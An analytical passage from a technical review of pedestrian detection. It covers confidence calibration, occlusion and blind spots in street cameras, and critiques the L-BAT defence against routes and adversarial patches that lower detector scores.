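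D-ECE also does not account for how well a box fits. Kuzucu and colleagues describe two cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the ideal scores are 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, although the second box is on a real car. They propose training the score to match the IoU itself, which would make the ideal scores 0.74 and 0.48. These scores give more information about the box, but a score of 0.48 no longer means a 48 per cent chance that anything is there.

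Their most useful result for an operator concerns the data behind the correction. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve from raw scores to corrected ones that never slopes downwards. The detector was D-DETR, tested on COCO:

| Images used to fit the correction | D-ECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.128 | 44.1 |
| Objects365, another image collection | 0.142 | 44.1 |
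| COCO | 0.013 | 44.1 |

With images from another collection, the correction made calibration slightly worse. A correction fitted to daytime footage of Broadway may therefore be wrong at night or at Shibuya Crossing. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) also warns against judging calibration on the detector's own training images, because the detector's performance on them isn't typical.

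The average precision stayed at 44.1 throughout because the curve never moves a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one. The scores became far more accurate, but the detector was no better at separating objects from background. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar result for fog in street images, where isotonic regression improved calibration but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. It adds that thresholds tuned on ordinary images can't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

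### When people are only a few pixels wide

For very small figures, it is hard even to define a correct box. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared images from drones, where the median person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. They added a training penalty that pushes a score towards 1 if the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 and towards 0 otherwise. The penalty is meant to improve calibration, but it increased calibration error in all three groups of images, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least from the background.

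A small misplacement lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one. If a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 vertically, its IoU is 0.30. The same shift leaves a box 32 pixels wide and 96 high with an IoU of 0.87. Distant people in street footage can be as small as the first box, so a detector may learn to give them low scores even when it has located them almost perfectly.

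Zhang and Su replaced the IoU with a measure based on distance in pixels. For two boxes of the same size whose centres are *d* pixels apart, it equals e^(−d/15.6), so the shift in the example gives 0.87 whatever the size of the box. This reduced the calibration error, while average precision stayed at about 0.94. Among boxes with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8 per cent were correct by their measure.

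That share is based on a lenient matching rule. A box 4 pixels wide that is off by 4 pixels doesn't overlap the person at all but still scores 0.77. The limit of 0.5 allows an error of nearly 11 pixels, almost the width of a typical person in these images. This is accurate enough for a search team that needs a rough location, but not for counting people in a crowd.

### People without a score

Calibration covers only the boxes that a detector draws. Küppers and colleagues point out that matching scores to recall, the share of people found, would require including the people the detector missed, who have no scores. They therefore use precision, the share of boxes that are correct, which can be high in a zone where the detector misses most people.

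Suppose 50 people crossed zone A and 200 crossed zone B, and each correct box marks a different person. The detector found 80 per cent of the people in zone A but only 40 per cent in zone B. Zone B is therefore the worse blind spot, even though its boxes are more reliable. Correcting the scores could not reveal this, because the detector gave no output for the 120 people it missed in zone B.

Riedlinger and colleagues describe the same gap for cars. A standard detector doesn't estimate the probability that an area without boxes is empty, so a planning program may assume that it is. Their alternative predicts the density of object centres at every pixel. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of objects, Λ, and the chance that the region contains none is e^(−Λ). That chance is 95 per cent if Λ is 0.05 and 37 per cent if Λ is 1.

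They report that these probabilities are well calibrated and that the model detects objects about as well as standard detectors. But it still learns from the same kind of camera images, so if a van completely hides someone, the model can at best learn that people tend to be found in such places. It is also unclear whether a printed pattern that lowers a detector's scores would lower the predicted density too.

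A car's planning program can allow for hidden pedestrians without help from the detector. In *Navigation under uncertainty* (2024), the program assumes that each hidden area could contain up to two pedestrians. As the car moves and sees more of the area without finding anyone, the program narrows down where they could be and eventually rules them out. The paper demonstrates the method on a few selected traffic scenes, so the results don't show how often it would prevent a collision.

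### One low score, several causes

When a detector gives a person a low-confidence box, the score alone can't show whether the cause is distance, an obstacle or an attack. Researchers can work out the cause afterwards on labelled images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses labels that mark each person's visible pixels to sort missed people by whether objects, other people or both were hiding them. A camera in operation has no such labels, so it needs a separate measurement to identify the cause.

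*Occlusion for Free* derives a measure of occlusion from two estimates of a person's distance. The height of the person's box gives the first, because people further away look smaller. A depth program, which estimates the distance to every visible surface in a single image, gives the second. If a car hides the person's legs, the nearest surface inside the box belongs to the car, so the depth estimate is too short. In one KITTI image, the two estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a visible pedestrian, but 20.8 and 13.6 metres for a partly hidden one.

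The method flags occlusion by multiplying the smallest depth in the box by the height of the box in pixels. A low result suggests that something stands in front of the person. The result was lower for a heavily occluded pedestrian than for a visible one 91 per cent of the time, and between 89 and 93 per cent of the time when the two were at similar distances. True distance alone did little better than chance in those comparisons. This is good evidence that the measurement separates occlusion from distance, which the confidence score doesn't do.

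It was less reliable for partly occluded people, at 78 per cent. It was also less reliable for the third of boxes with the lowest scores, where the figure for heavy occlusion was 87 per cent. On a recording from the team's low-mounted robot, a version with a fixed cut-off did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The team hasn't tested it at night, in rain or in dense crowds. It also needs a box, so it can't help with people the detector misses.

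The same comparison could also help detect attacks. A flat pattern on someone's chest is at the same distance as the person, so the two estimates should agree. A low score for a large, well-lit person with no sign of an obstacle would then be suspicious. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a pattern might mislead the depth program as well.

According to *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), a patch can lower confidence scores enough to suppress every detection in an image, leaving none to investigate. The paper's defence therefore looks for objects that suddenly disappear between frames instead of relying on the scores.

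Calibration doesn't protect against this either, because it describes averages. Suppose that in ordinary footage, one in ten boxes with a score of 0.1 contains a person. A box that scores 0.1 because of an attacker's patch always contains a person. One such box among thousands won't noticeably change the calibration error, so the system would look well calibrated even while it misses the attacker.

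### Weak boxes can still be useful

Low scores can still be useful. The tracker by Zhang and colleagues uses low-scoring boxes to keep following people it has already found. They compared it with SORT, an older tracker that uses only high-scoring boxes, on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos from fixed and moving cameras. The usual accuracy measure, MOTA, subtracts missed people, false boxes and identity mix-ups from a perfect score of 100. SORT scored 74.6 and the new tracker scored 76.6, which means it made two fewer errors for every 100 labelled appearances of a person. The new tracker confused one person with another 159 times, compared with 291 times for SORT.

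Most of the low-scoring boxes that the tracker recovered contained real people, even in videos where most low-scoring boxes were false. Matching these boxes by position worked better than matching them by appearance, because the people in them are often blurred or heavily occluded.

This helps with someone who walks behind a pole in the middle of a crossing, but less with someone who stays in a blind spot throughout, because the tracker misses anyone who never gets a high-scoring box. O'Shea-Wheller reports that the tracker in its default form often loses a person when their score changes and then gives them a new identity, so a city would count one pedestrian several times.

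A car can also respond to a low-scoring box by slowing down gently, without treating it as a confirmed pedestrian. Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, and slowing down would prevent the collision. The car should then slow down whenever the chance that a person is there exceeds 0.1 per cent. Applying this rule requires knowing how often boxes with very low scores are right, which a calibration test that ignores scores below 0.3 doesn't measure. If the scores in that range are too high, the car will keep slowing down for shadows.

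### Noisy images and unfamiliar ones

Some researchers try to replace the single score with separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, a distinction explained in *JUCAL* (2026). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information in the input, and more training data won't reduce it, although an additional measurement might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and should shrink with more data. A person half hidden by a pole mainly creates aleatoric uncertainty, which a second camera can reduce, while an unusual costume mainly creates epistemic uncertainty, which calls for more training images.

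*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each box in the MOT17 videos. A separate image model converts the contents of the box into a list of numbers. The aleatoric estimate is the distance between this list and the average for ordinary detections. The epistemic estimate combines three signs of unfamiliarity, such as having few similar examples. The system switches to a larger detector if only the epistemic estimate is high. It doesn't switch when the aleatoric estimate is high, because extra computing can't restore information missing from the image.

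In one of the videos, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with the error of the box (1 minus its IoU), so it accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in that error. It could plausibly flag occluded people, since their boxes tend to fit worse. In *Occlusion for Free*, 15 per cent of the boxes around largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10 per cent too short, compared with 1 per cent for visible ones. But boxes can fit badly for other reasons, so the correlation isn't a direct test of whether the estimate detects occlusion.

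The two estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.048) across 21,324 detections. Kumar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the estimates measure different things. But they chose the weights in the epistemic estimate partly to reduce the correlation, which weakens this evidence. *OCCUQ* (2025) cautions that in many cases the two kinds of uncertainty can't be separated.

Even separating them wouldn't necessarily identify the cause of a low score. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which uses laser scans instead of camera images, found the highest aleatoric uncertainty at object boundaries, on distant objects and in occluded areas. High aleatoric uncertainty could therefore come from distance or occlusion, just as a low confidence score could.

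The correlations from MOT17 can't be assumed to hold for attacked pedestrians, because the people in those videos weren't wearing patches. A printed pattern is probably unlike the model's training data, so the epistemic estimate might rise. But the aleatoric estimate might rise too, because it measures distance from the average detection, and even a sharp image of a strange shirt could be far from average. The system might then treat the attack as a blurry picture and not use the larger detector. If the patch removes the box, neither estimate can be calculated.

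An uncertainty estimate for the whole image does not need a box. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) proposes one that lets a detector flag a scene for a human to check. This suits fog or a dirty lens, which affect the entire picture. A distant person 11 pixels tall and 5 wide covers about 0.02 per cent of a frame of 640 by 360 pixels, so missing them would hardly change the estimate.

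## Does raising scores in blind spots improve detection?

To counter L-PET, Shams and colleagues propose the Location-Based Adaptive Threshold (L-BAT), which raises a box's score if people in that part of the image usually score low. In their tests, all five detectors found more people with L-BAT but also raised more false alarms. L-BAT has the same effect as lowering the detection threshold by a different amount in each part of the image. The published results don't show that this works better than lowering the threshold by the same amount everywhere.

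### How L-BAT changes a score

The operator first builds a confidence heatmap from footage of the scene. For each new image, L-BAT then works like this:

1. Run the detector and take its "person" boxes.
2. For each box, average the heatmap values of the pixels inside it. Call this average *t*.
3. Divide the box's score *c* by *t*, and cap the result at 1.

The new score is therefore min(1, *c*/*t*).

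Suppose *t* is 0.5. The score of a box around a real person rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the score of a false box rises from 0.30 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the system used to discard both boxes and now keeps both.

A box passes a threshold τ on the new score, *c*/*t*, if *c* is at least τ*t*. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 on the new score is equivalent to 0.25 on the old one. Since *t* is an average of scores, it is never above 1, so τ*t* is never above τ. L-BAT can therefore add boxes to the output but never remove one, which means that neither TPR nor FPR can fall at a given threshold.

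L-BAT doesn't create boxes, so it can't help with people the detector proposed no box for. It may also help least where the detector misses the most people. In the earlier example, the detector missed 60 of 100 people at the spot with a heatmap value of 0.8 and nobody at the spot with a value of 0.6. With τ at 0.5, L-BAT lowers the threshold to 0.40 at the first spot and to 0.30 at the second.

### When adjusting for location helps

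L-BAT never ranks a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one with the same *t*, so it can separate people from background better only by reordering boxes at different spots. Whether this helps depends on the scores of false boxes in the blind spot.

Suppose *t* is 0.9 in a strong area and 0.5 in a blind spot. Two people in the strong area score 0.95 and 0.85, and two in the blind spot score 0.55 and 0.40. Each area also has one false box. The table compares a global threshold of 0.40 with L-BAT at τ = 0.5, which is equivalent to thresholds on the original scores of 0.45 in the strong area and 0.25 in the blind spot. Both rules find all four people.

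| False box, strong area | False box, blind spot | False alarms, global threshold | False alarms, L-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both the people and the false box score lower in the blind spot, and L-BAT does better. No global threshold could find all four people without keeping the false box at 0.42. In the second row, only the people score lower in the blind spot, and L-BAT does worse. A heatmap can't show which case applies to a street because it averages true and false boxes.

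*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* proves that expected average precision is highest when boxes are ranked by their probability of being correct. L-BAT therefore improves the ranking only if *c*/*t* follows that probability more closely than *c* does. L-BAT uses no labels, so it does not measure the probability.

The cap at 1 also discards information. Every box that scores at least *t* gets a new score of 1, so where *t* is 0.5, a clear detection at 0.95 and a doubtful one at 0.52 become equal. No threshold can then separate them, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms would have to go back to the original scores.

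L-BAT raises the scores of some false boxes by a lot. Suppose the detector mistakes a poster for a person in every frame, with a score of 0.3, and nobody ever walks in front of it. The heatmap value there is 0.3, so L-BAT raises the poster's score to 1.

Another problem is that the heatmap stores a zero for every pixel where the earlier footage contained no boxes, and the published algorithm includes these zeros when it calculates *t*. If half of a new box covers such pixels and the other half covers pixels with a value of 0.6, *t* is 0.3, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.67. If every pixel in the box is zero, the program divides by zero. An operator could fix this by leaving out the zeros and setting a minimum for *t*.

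### More people and more false alarms

Shams and colleagues tested each detector with and without L-BAT on the recordings from Shibuya Crossing, Broadway and Castro Street. The table gives averages over all 17. "Mean score" covers only the boxes that counted as hits.

| Detector | TPR: original | L-BAT | FPR: original | L-BAT | Mean score: original | L-BAT | AUC: original | L-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
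| Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RTMDet | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SSD | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The paper's text gives Faster R-CNN's FPR with L-BAT as 0.24, but the average over the 17 recordings is 0.22. YOLOv3 shows the same pattern as the other detectors, with its TPR rising from 0.31 to 0.62 and its FPR from 0.07 to 0.13 on the 12 recordings from Shibuya and Broadway.

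With L-BAT, Faster R-CNN detected three more of every 100 people and raised false alarms in three more of every 100 empty areas. SSD detected 54 more of every 100 people and raised false alarms in 14 more of every 100 empty areas, so many of the boxes it had discarded must have been on real people.

The rise in the mean score is not evidence of better detection. If four boxes at one spot score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, L-BAT changes them to 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. This raises their mean from 0.5 to 0.85, even if all four boxes are false.

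Finding more people can lower the mean score, just as it can lower a heatmap value. Shams and colleagues count the rise from 0.79 to 0.94 as one of L-BAT's improvements, but it comes from dividing by a number below 1.

### Would a lower global threshold do as well?

If *t* were the same everywhere, L-BAT would be equivalent to lowering the global threshold. A fair test would therefore compare L-BAT with the original detector at the threshold that gives the same FPR. For Faster R-CNN, this means lowering the threshold until the FPR reaches 0.22 and checking whether the TPR is below 0.96. Shams and colleagues don't report this comparison.

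The AUC normally covers all thresholds, but the original detectors' AUCs seem to reflect little more than one. If an ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. For the original SSD, this formula gives 0.565, and the reported AUC is 0.57. For RTMDet, both figures are 0.69. The AUC calculation probably ignored boxes that scored below the threshold.

An AUC calculated that way can rise just because the operator lowers the threshold. In the earlier example with five people and five empty areas, the AUC was 0.88. It falls to 0.80 if the program first sets every score below 0.5 to zero, but stays at 0.88 if the program does this only to scores below 0.1. The detector is equally good in all three cases. The rise in SSD's AUC from 0.57 to 0.77 could come from the same effect.

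The paper doesn't state the detection threshold, but it was at most 0.35, because the original SSD's hits had a mean score of 0.35 on several Broadway recordings and a box must reach the threshold to count as a hit. The routes on SSD's heatmaps had average means of 0.35 to 0.39 and average maxima of 0.43 to 0.52. With *t* between 0.35 and 0.52, a threshold of 0.35 on the new score corresponds to between 0.12 and 0.18 on the old one. The test therefore probably compared SSD at a threshold of about 0.3 with SSD at a much lower one.

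The differences between detectors also suggest that location contributed little. If location mattered most, the detectors whose scores vary most across the scene should gain most from L-BAT. Faster R-CNN's heatmaps vary the most, with average route means from 0.52 to 0.65 and maxima from 0.71 to 0.80, but its AUC didn't rise. RTMDet's heatmaps are much flatter, with means from 0.32 to 0.37 and maxima from 0.39 to 0.45, so L-BAT lowers its threshold by nearly the same factor everywhere, yet its AUC rose by 0.16.

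Using location may help slightly at Shibuya Crossing, where Faster R-CNN's AUC rose by 0.01 or 0.02 on all six recordings. Across all 17 recordings, it rose on 11, stayed the same on four and fell on two, both from Broadway in daytime. These changes are so small that a few wrong labels could account for them.

### Problems with the labels

The labels for this test, both the people and the empty rectangles, came from SSD. The positives therefore leave out the people SSD missed, whom a defence for blind spots most needs to find. The team also didn't report results by location, so it's unclear whether any of the additional detections came from blind spots.

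SSD's test results also conflict with its labelling results. SSD had found every positive sample during labelling, but in the test it found only 18 per cent of them, and it raised false alarms in 5 per cent of the rectangles that had been empty during labelling. A stricter threshold in the test would explain the misses but not the false alarms, because raising a threshold can't add boxes. The team may have used a different version of SSD for the labels, or some rectangles may have touched a person's box. If the same SSD had produced clean labels, lowering its global threshold to the labelling level would have given a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, much better than L-BAT.

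Any overlap with the sample counted as a hit, so a box around someone else could count if it touched the edge of the person's box. In a dense crowd, this happens more often as the threshold falls and more boxes appear, so some of the added hits may be people the detector still missed.

The labels can also make L-BAT look worse than it is. Faster R-CNN's original FPR was between 0.24 and 0.38 at crowded Shibuya Crossing, but only between 0.05 and 0.07 on Castro Street. Some of the "false alarms" at Shibuya were probably real people whom SSD had missed. If so, part of the increase in FPR with L-BAT comes from detecting more real people.

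Another reason for doubt is that Shams and colleagues may have built L-BAT's maps from the same footage they tested it on. They used the heatmap recordings for the test and don't mention separate footage for L-BAT's maps. If they did reuse the footage, each test box's score helped set the *t* that L-BAT then divided it by, which would not happen with new footage. At a spot with only one box in four hours, *t* equals that box's own score, so its new score is 1 whether the box contains a person or a shadow.

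### Does L-BAT stop L-PET?

Shams and colleagues claim that L-BAT reduces L-PET's advantage with Faster R-CNN from 0.09 to 0.0 in the maximum score and from 0.13 to 0.08 in the mean. These figures compare L-PET routes with L-BAT to ordinary routes without it, but L-BAT raises the scores on ordinary routes too. L-PET's average maximum was 0.80 with L-BAT, the same as for ordinary routes without it.

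With L-BAT applied to all three types of route, the average maximum is 0.80 for L-PET and 0.86 for direct and random routes, a gap of 0.06. L-BAT widens the gap in the mean from 0.07 to 0.09 compared with direct routes, and from 0.13 to 0.15 compared with random ones.

The table gives L-PET's advantage over direct routes for all five detectors, calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Detector | Gap in maximum: original | L-BAT | Gap in mean: original | L-BAT |
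|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SSD | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| RTMDet | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The gap in the maximum shrank for three detectors, stayed the same for SSD and grew for YOLOv3. The gap in the mean didn't shrink for any detector. L-BAT therefore leaves most of L-PET's relative advantage in place. It still makes a walker more likely to be detected, because detection depends on the score for the walker's own route and the threshold, not on the scores for other routes. A lower global threshold would also make detection more likely.

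The remaining gap is surprising. If L-BAT divides every score by the usual score at that spot, the new average should be close to 1 everywhere, apart from the effect of the cap, and all routes should have similar scores. But with SSD, the mean on direct routes rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Shams and colleagues suggest that detectors such as SSD gained little because L-PET found better routes through areas that were already weak. That can't fully explain the small gain on direct routes, which aren't chosen to pass through weak areas.

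A more likely reason is that L-BAT lets many weak boxes past the threshold, and these bring the new heatmap's averages back down. This could also explain why, in one of the night recordings on Castro Street, Faster R-CNN's average maximum on direct routes fell from 0.93 to 0.82 with L-BAT, even though L-BAT can't lower any box's score. New random start and end points may also have contributed. Either way, comparing averages on two heatmaps is a poor way to tell whether a walker would be detected, and counting detections along each route would be better.

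### Limits of the defence

Each heatmap works only for one location, lighting condition and detector architecture. A city with 1,000 cameras and four lighting conditions would therefore need 4,000 heatmaps, and a new set if it changed detectors. Making them requires mainly computing, since they need no human labels, but the operator must also notice when a camera has moved.

The effect of using the wrong map depends on whether its scores are too high or too low. Suppose the usual score at a spot is 0.9 by day and 0.5 at night, and τ is 0.5. Using the daytime map at night sets the threshold to 0.45 instead of 0.25, so L-BAT helps little. Using the night map by day sets the threshold to 0.25 instead of 0.45, which probably adds false alarms.

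Shams and colleagues say that L-BAT is not meant to withstand adversarial patches, and they did not test it against any. In principle, it could make a patch less effective in a blind spot. If a pedestrian usually scores 0.58 there and the threshold is 0.5, a patch only has to lower the score by 0.08 to hide them. L-BAT lowers the threshold at that spot to 0.29, so the patch would have to halve the score, as it would anywhere else. A patch that lowers the score to 0.25 would still hide the pedestrian.

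L-BAT helps less when a person's score is low for reasons other than location. For example, someone carrying a large umbrella might score 0.40 where others usually score 0.9. L-BAT raises that score only to 0.44, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 still misses them.

An attacker could also interfere with the map. Suppose 100 boxes at a weak spot have an average score of 0.4. An accomplice who faces the camera there for ten minutes adds 300 boxes, at one frame every two seconds. If these score 0.9, the average rises to 0.78, and the threshold at the spot rises from 0.20 to 0.39. At worst, this cancels L-BAT's benefit, because the threshold can't rise above the original 0.5. The operator could prevent most of this increase by counting each person once instead of once per frame.

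### Thresholds set with labelled footage

Calibration by zone also adjusts scores by location, but it uses labels to measure how often boxes are right. It therefore lowers the scores in a blind spot if boxes there are right less often than their scores suggest. L-BAT would raise them, because it uses only the typical scores at that spot, which are low.

Calibrating groups separately may improve detection only slightly, though. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* divided detections on COCO photographs into three groups by box size and corrected each group separately. The simplest correction replaced all scores in a range with one value, which lowered average precision from 40.1 to 35.7 because it removed the order within each range. A smoother version that kept the order raised average precision from 40.1 to 40.4. L-BAT's cap also removes the order among high-scoring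 boxes, so it could lower average precision too.

Blind spots provide few labelled boxes, so a score correction that divides them into many groups is unreliable. Küppers and colleagues found that smooth functions of score, position and size needed far fewer parameters than groups, and gave better results when the correction used several box properties at once. A city could fit one such function to a whole scene instead of calibrating each patch of pavement separately.

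A threshold can also depend on distance instead of location. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026), in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, use a depth program to estimate how far away each box is. They use labelled images to fit a curve that gives a threshold for each distance. They choose the curve that finds the most objects without producing over 10 per cent more false detections than a uniform threshold. In the best case, the new thresholds recovered 95 real objects for every extra false detection. This ratio alone doesn't show how many objects a slightly lower uniform threshold would have recovered.

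They prove that the threshold that minimises loss at a given distance is the lowest score at which the odds that a box is right reach the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep boxes that have at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes the same rule for individual boxes. Under this rule, location and distance matter only if they change the chance that a box with a given score is right.

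In Kassem Sbeyti and Klein's data for the detector YOLOv11 on drone images, more than 80 per cent of distant boxes were right at scores as low as 0.5. This supports L-BAT's premise that a uniform threshold can discard good detections in weak areas. But few boxes with scores below 0.2 were right at any distance, so lowering the threshold that far mainly added false detections. L-BAT has no lower limit, and with *t* at 0.3 and τ at 0.5, it keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.15. Many distant objects also had no box, or only one scoring below 0.1, and Kassem Sbeyti and Klein treat these as objects that no threshold can recover.

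Another approach is to fix the acceptable share of misses and report how many false alarms it costs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* does this for all kinds of road objects in images from vehicles, with a limit of 20 per cent. With *n* labelled images for one type of weather, the program picks the highest threshold at which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average share missed + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.2.

With 99 images, the average share missed can be at most 19.2 per cent. This leaves a small margin for chance variation in the sample, and the limit holds on average for new images from the same conditions.

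On one set of images, a detector with a single threshold missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each type of weather kept misses below the 20 per cent limit, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another set, a detector with a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Night thresholds brought misses within the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A local threshold can thus meet its target for misses and still produce too many false alarms to be useful in an alarm system. If more than 20 per cent of people in a blind spot get no box from the detector, no threshold can meet the limit there.

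### A test that would settle the matter

A fair test of L-BAT needs three recordings of the same scene, made on different days in similar light. The first would supply the heatmap. The second would be used to set each method's threshold so that all the methods raised the same number of false alarms per frame, and the third to compare them. Human annotators would mark every visible person in the second and third recordings, including people the detector drew no box around.

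The team would compare L-BAT, calibration by zone, and the original detector with a lower global threshold. To count as a hit, a predicted box would need an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person's labelled box. The team should define the blind spots in advance, for example as everything beyond 40 metres and the area behind a pole, and report their results separately from those for the rest of the scene. It should also report how many people had no predicted box at any score, because none of the three methods can find them.

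Such a test wouldn't need to be very large if it compared the methods on the same people. Suppose that, out of every 100 people in blind spots, L-BAT detects 7.5 whom the global threshold misses, and the global threshold detects 2.5 whom L-BAT misses. Testing about 310 such people would then give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level. Each person should count only once, however many frames they appear in.

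Shams and colleagues could run an easier check on their existing recordings. They would replace *t* with a single value for the whole scene, which turns L-BAT into a lower global threshold, and choose the value that keeps the FPR the same. They could also shuffle the heatmap so that each spot gets the value of another. If L-BAT detected as many people with the constant or the shuffled heatmap as with the real one, its gains would not depend on where people stand.

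## Can training, clothing or extra sensors make hidden pedestrians easier to detect?

L-BAT can't help when the detector draws no box around a person. Better training might make it draw one, and clothing or another sensor might give it more information. Training on artificially hidden people helped on one set of images but not on others, and two of three cars never braked for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Radar can detect someone who is completely hidden from the camera. In one experiment, it did so 0.5 to 1.4 seconds before any part of the person came into view.

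### Covering people during training

A developer can cover part of each person in the training images and leave the label unchanged, so the detector has to learn from the parts that still show. GridMask erases a regular grid of squares, while Hide-and-Seek hides several patches at random. A-Fast-RCNN (2017) trained a second network to blank out the object features whose loss would make the detector fail, and the detector learned to handle these harder cases. These methods apply only during training, so the finished detector runs at the same speed.

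*Occlusion for Free* measured the effect on the detector YOLOv8x, with three training runs per set-up. GridMask raised average precision (at an IoU of 0.5) by 4.1 points on KITTI's hard cases, while Hide-and-Seek lowered it by 0.4 points on the hard cases in CityPersons. The table gives average precision for all pedestrians, including those in 350 street images from Lagos that none of the detectors had trained on.

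| Training images | Artificial occlusion | Test images from the same set | Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None | 88.1 | 44.8 |
| KITTI | GridMask | 89.0 | 41.5 |
| CityPersons | None | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| CityPersons | Hide-and-Seek | 71.7 | 70.8 |

The Lagos results with GridMask had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between training runs, so the drop may be due to chance. But there is no sign that training on images with people covered helped in a new city. The gain on KITTI may be overstated, because the team tried seven ways of covering people on each image set and the paper's comparison includes only one per set. The paper doesn't report false alarms separately.

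The team always left more than half of the body visible when they covered people. This may have limited the benefit, since Gilroy and colleagues found that most detectors got markedly worse only once more than half of the body was hidden. Covering more could cause false detections, because a detector that learns to recognise a person from one shoulder may also mistake a coat on a hook for a person.

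### Learning from the parts that show

Other methods teach the detector which part of a person is visible. Bi-box regression, from 2018, predicts one box around the visible part and another around the whole body, so annotators have to draw both. Attention modules give more weight to image features from visible parts. *Occlusion for Free* added one such module to the small detector YOLOv8n, and average precision on KITTI fell by 3.0 points overall and 5.5 on hard cases. This was a single training run, so it is weak evidence against attention in general.

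An ordinary detector already learns something about hidden body parts. KITTI's annotators draw a box around the whole body even when a car hides the legs, so a detector trained on these boxes has to estimate where the feet are, and it does this well. The largely occluded people whom YOLOv8x found were typically 1.81 metres tall, as estimated from their boxes and distances, compared with 1.83 metres for fully visible people. The main difficulty is detecting occluded people at all. YOLOv8x missed 27 per cent of those who were largely occluded, and a method that only improves the boxes would not recover them.

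### Training on the camera's own street

In Lagos, the choice of training images mattered far more than any treatment of occlusion. On the same 350 images, the detector trained on CityPersons scored 29 points higher than the one trained on KITTI. The two training sets differ in size, variety, camera and labelling rules, so it isn't clear which difference caused the gap.

With a fixed camera, a developer can match the training images to the scene exactly by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing detector on labelled frames from that camera. The pole, viewing angle and street lamps are the same every day. Labelling the frames takes the most work. In *Investigation of Emerging Sensing and AI/ML Technologies*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) labelled about 8,000 frames by hand for a single junction in New York, although the frames came from a laser scanner, not a camera.

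Using the detector's own boxes as labels would be much cheaper, but it would teach the detector to repeat its mistakes. At a spot where it misses 60 of 100 people, those 60 would be labelled as empty pavement. A tracker can partly solve this. If it follows someone to a pole and finds them again on the other side, they were presumably behind the pole in between, and software can propose a box there for an annotator to check.

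The annotators should also look at places where people wait. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that detectors more often miss people with their legs together, who are often waiting at a crossing or a traffic light.

Further training can replace some errors with others, as it did when the same team trained YOLOv12-S further on CityPersons. Neither that result nor the one from Lagos involved training on a fixed camera's own footage, which could produce a larger gain because it more closely matches what the detector will see in use. The developer would have to test the fine-tuned detector on footage from other days and count false alarms as well as misses. A detector tuned to one street may also get worse when roadworks change the view.

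### Patterns that help a detector

A printed pattern can lower a detector's score, so another should be able to raise it. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reversed the procedure for making adversarial patches. The program pastes a patch onto training images at random positions and angles, but adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the model's error instead of raising it. The model is left unchanged.

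They worked mainly with classifiers, which name the object in a picture but don't draw boxes. On images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as frost and fog, a patch covering 5 per cent of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the program had not optimised it for any of them. They also taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed them from many angles:

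| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Model plane | 67% | 83% |

All eight percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so each probably comes from only 18 photographs.

During training, the patch could appear anywhere in the picture, not only on the object. The classifier must therefore have learned little about the object from the patch and responded largely to the patch itself. This could be a problem for a pedestrian detector, because a pattern that signals "person" might also make it detect a person when someone sticks the pattern on a lamp post.

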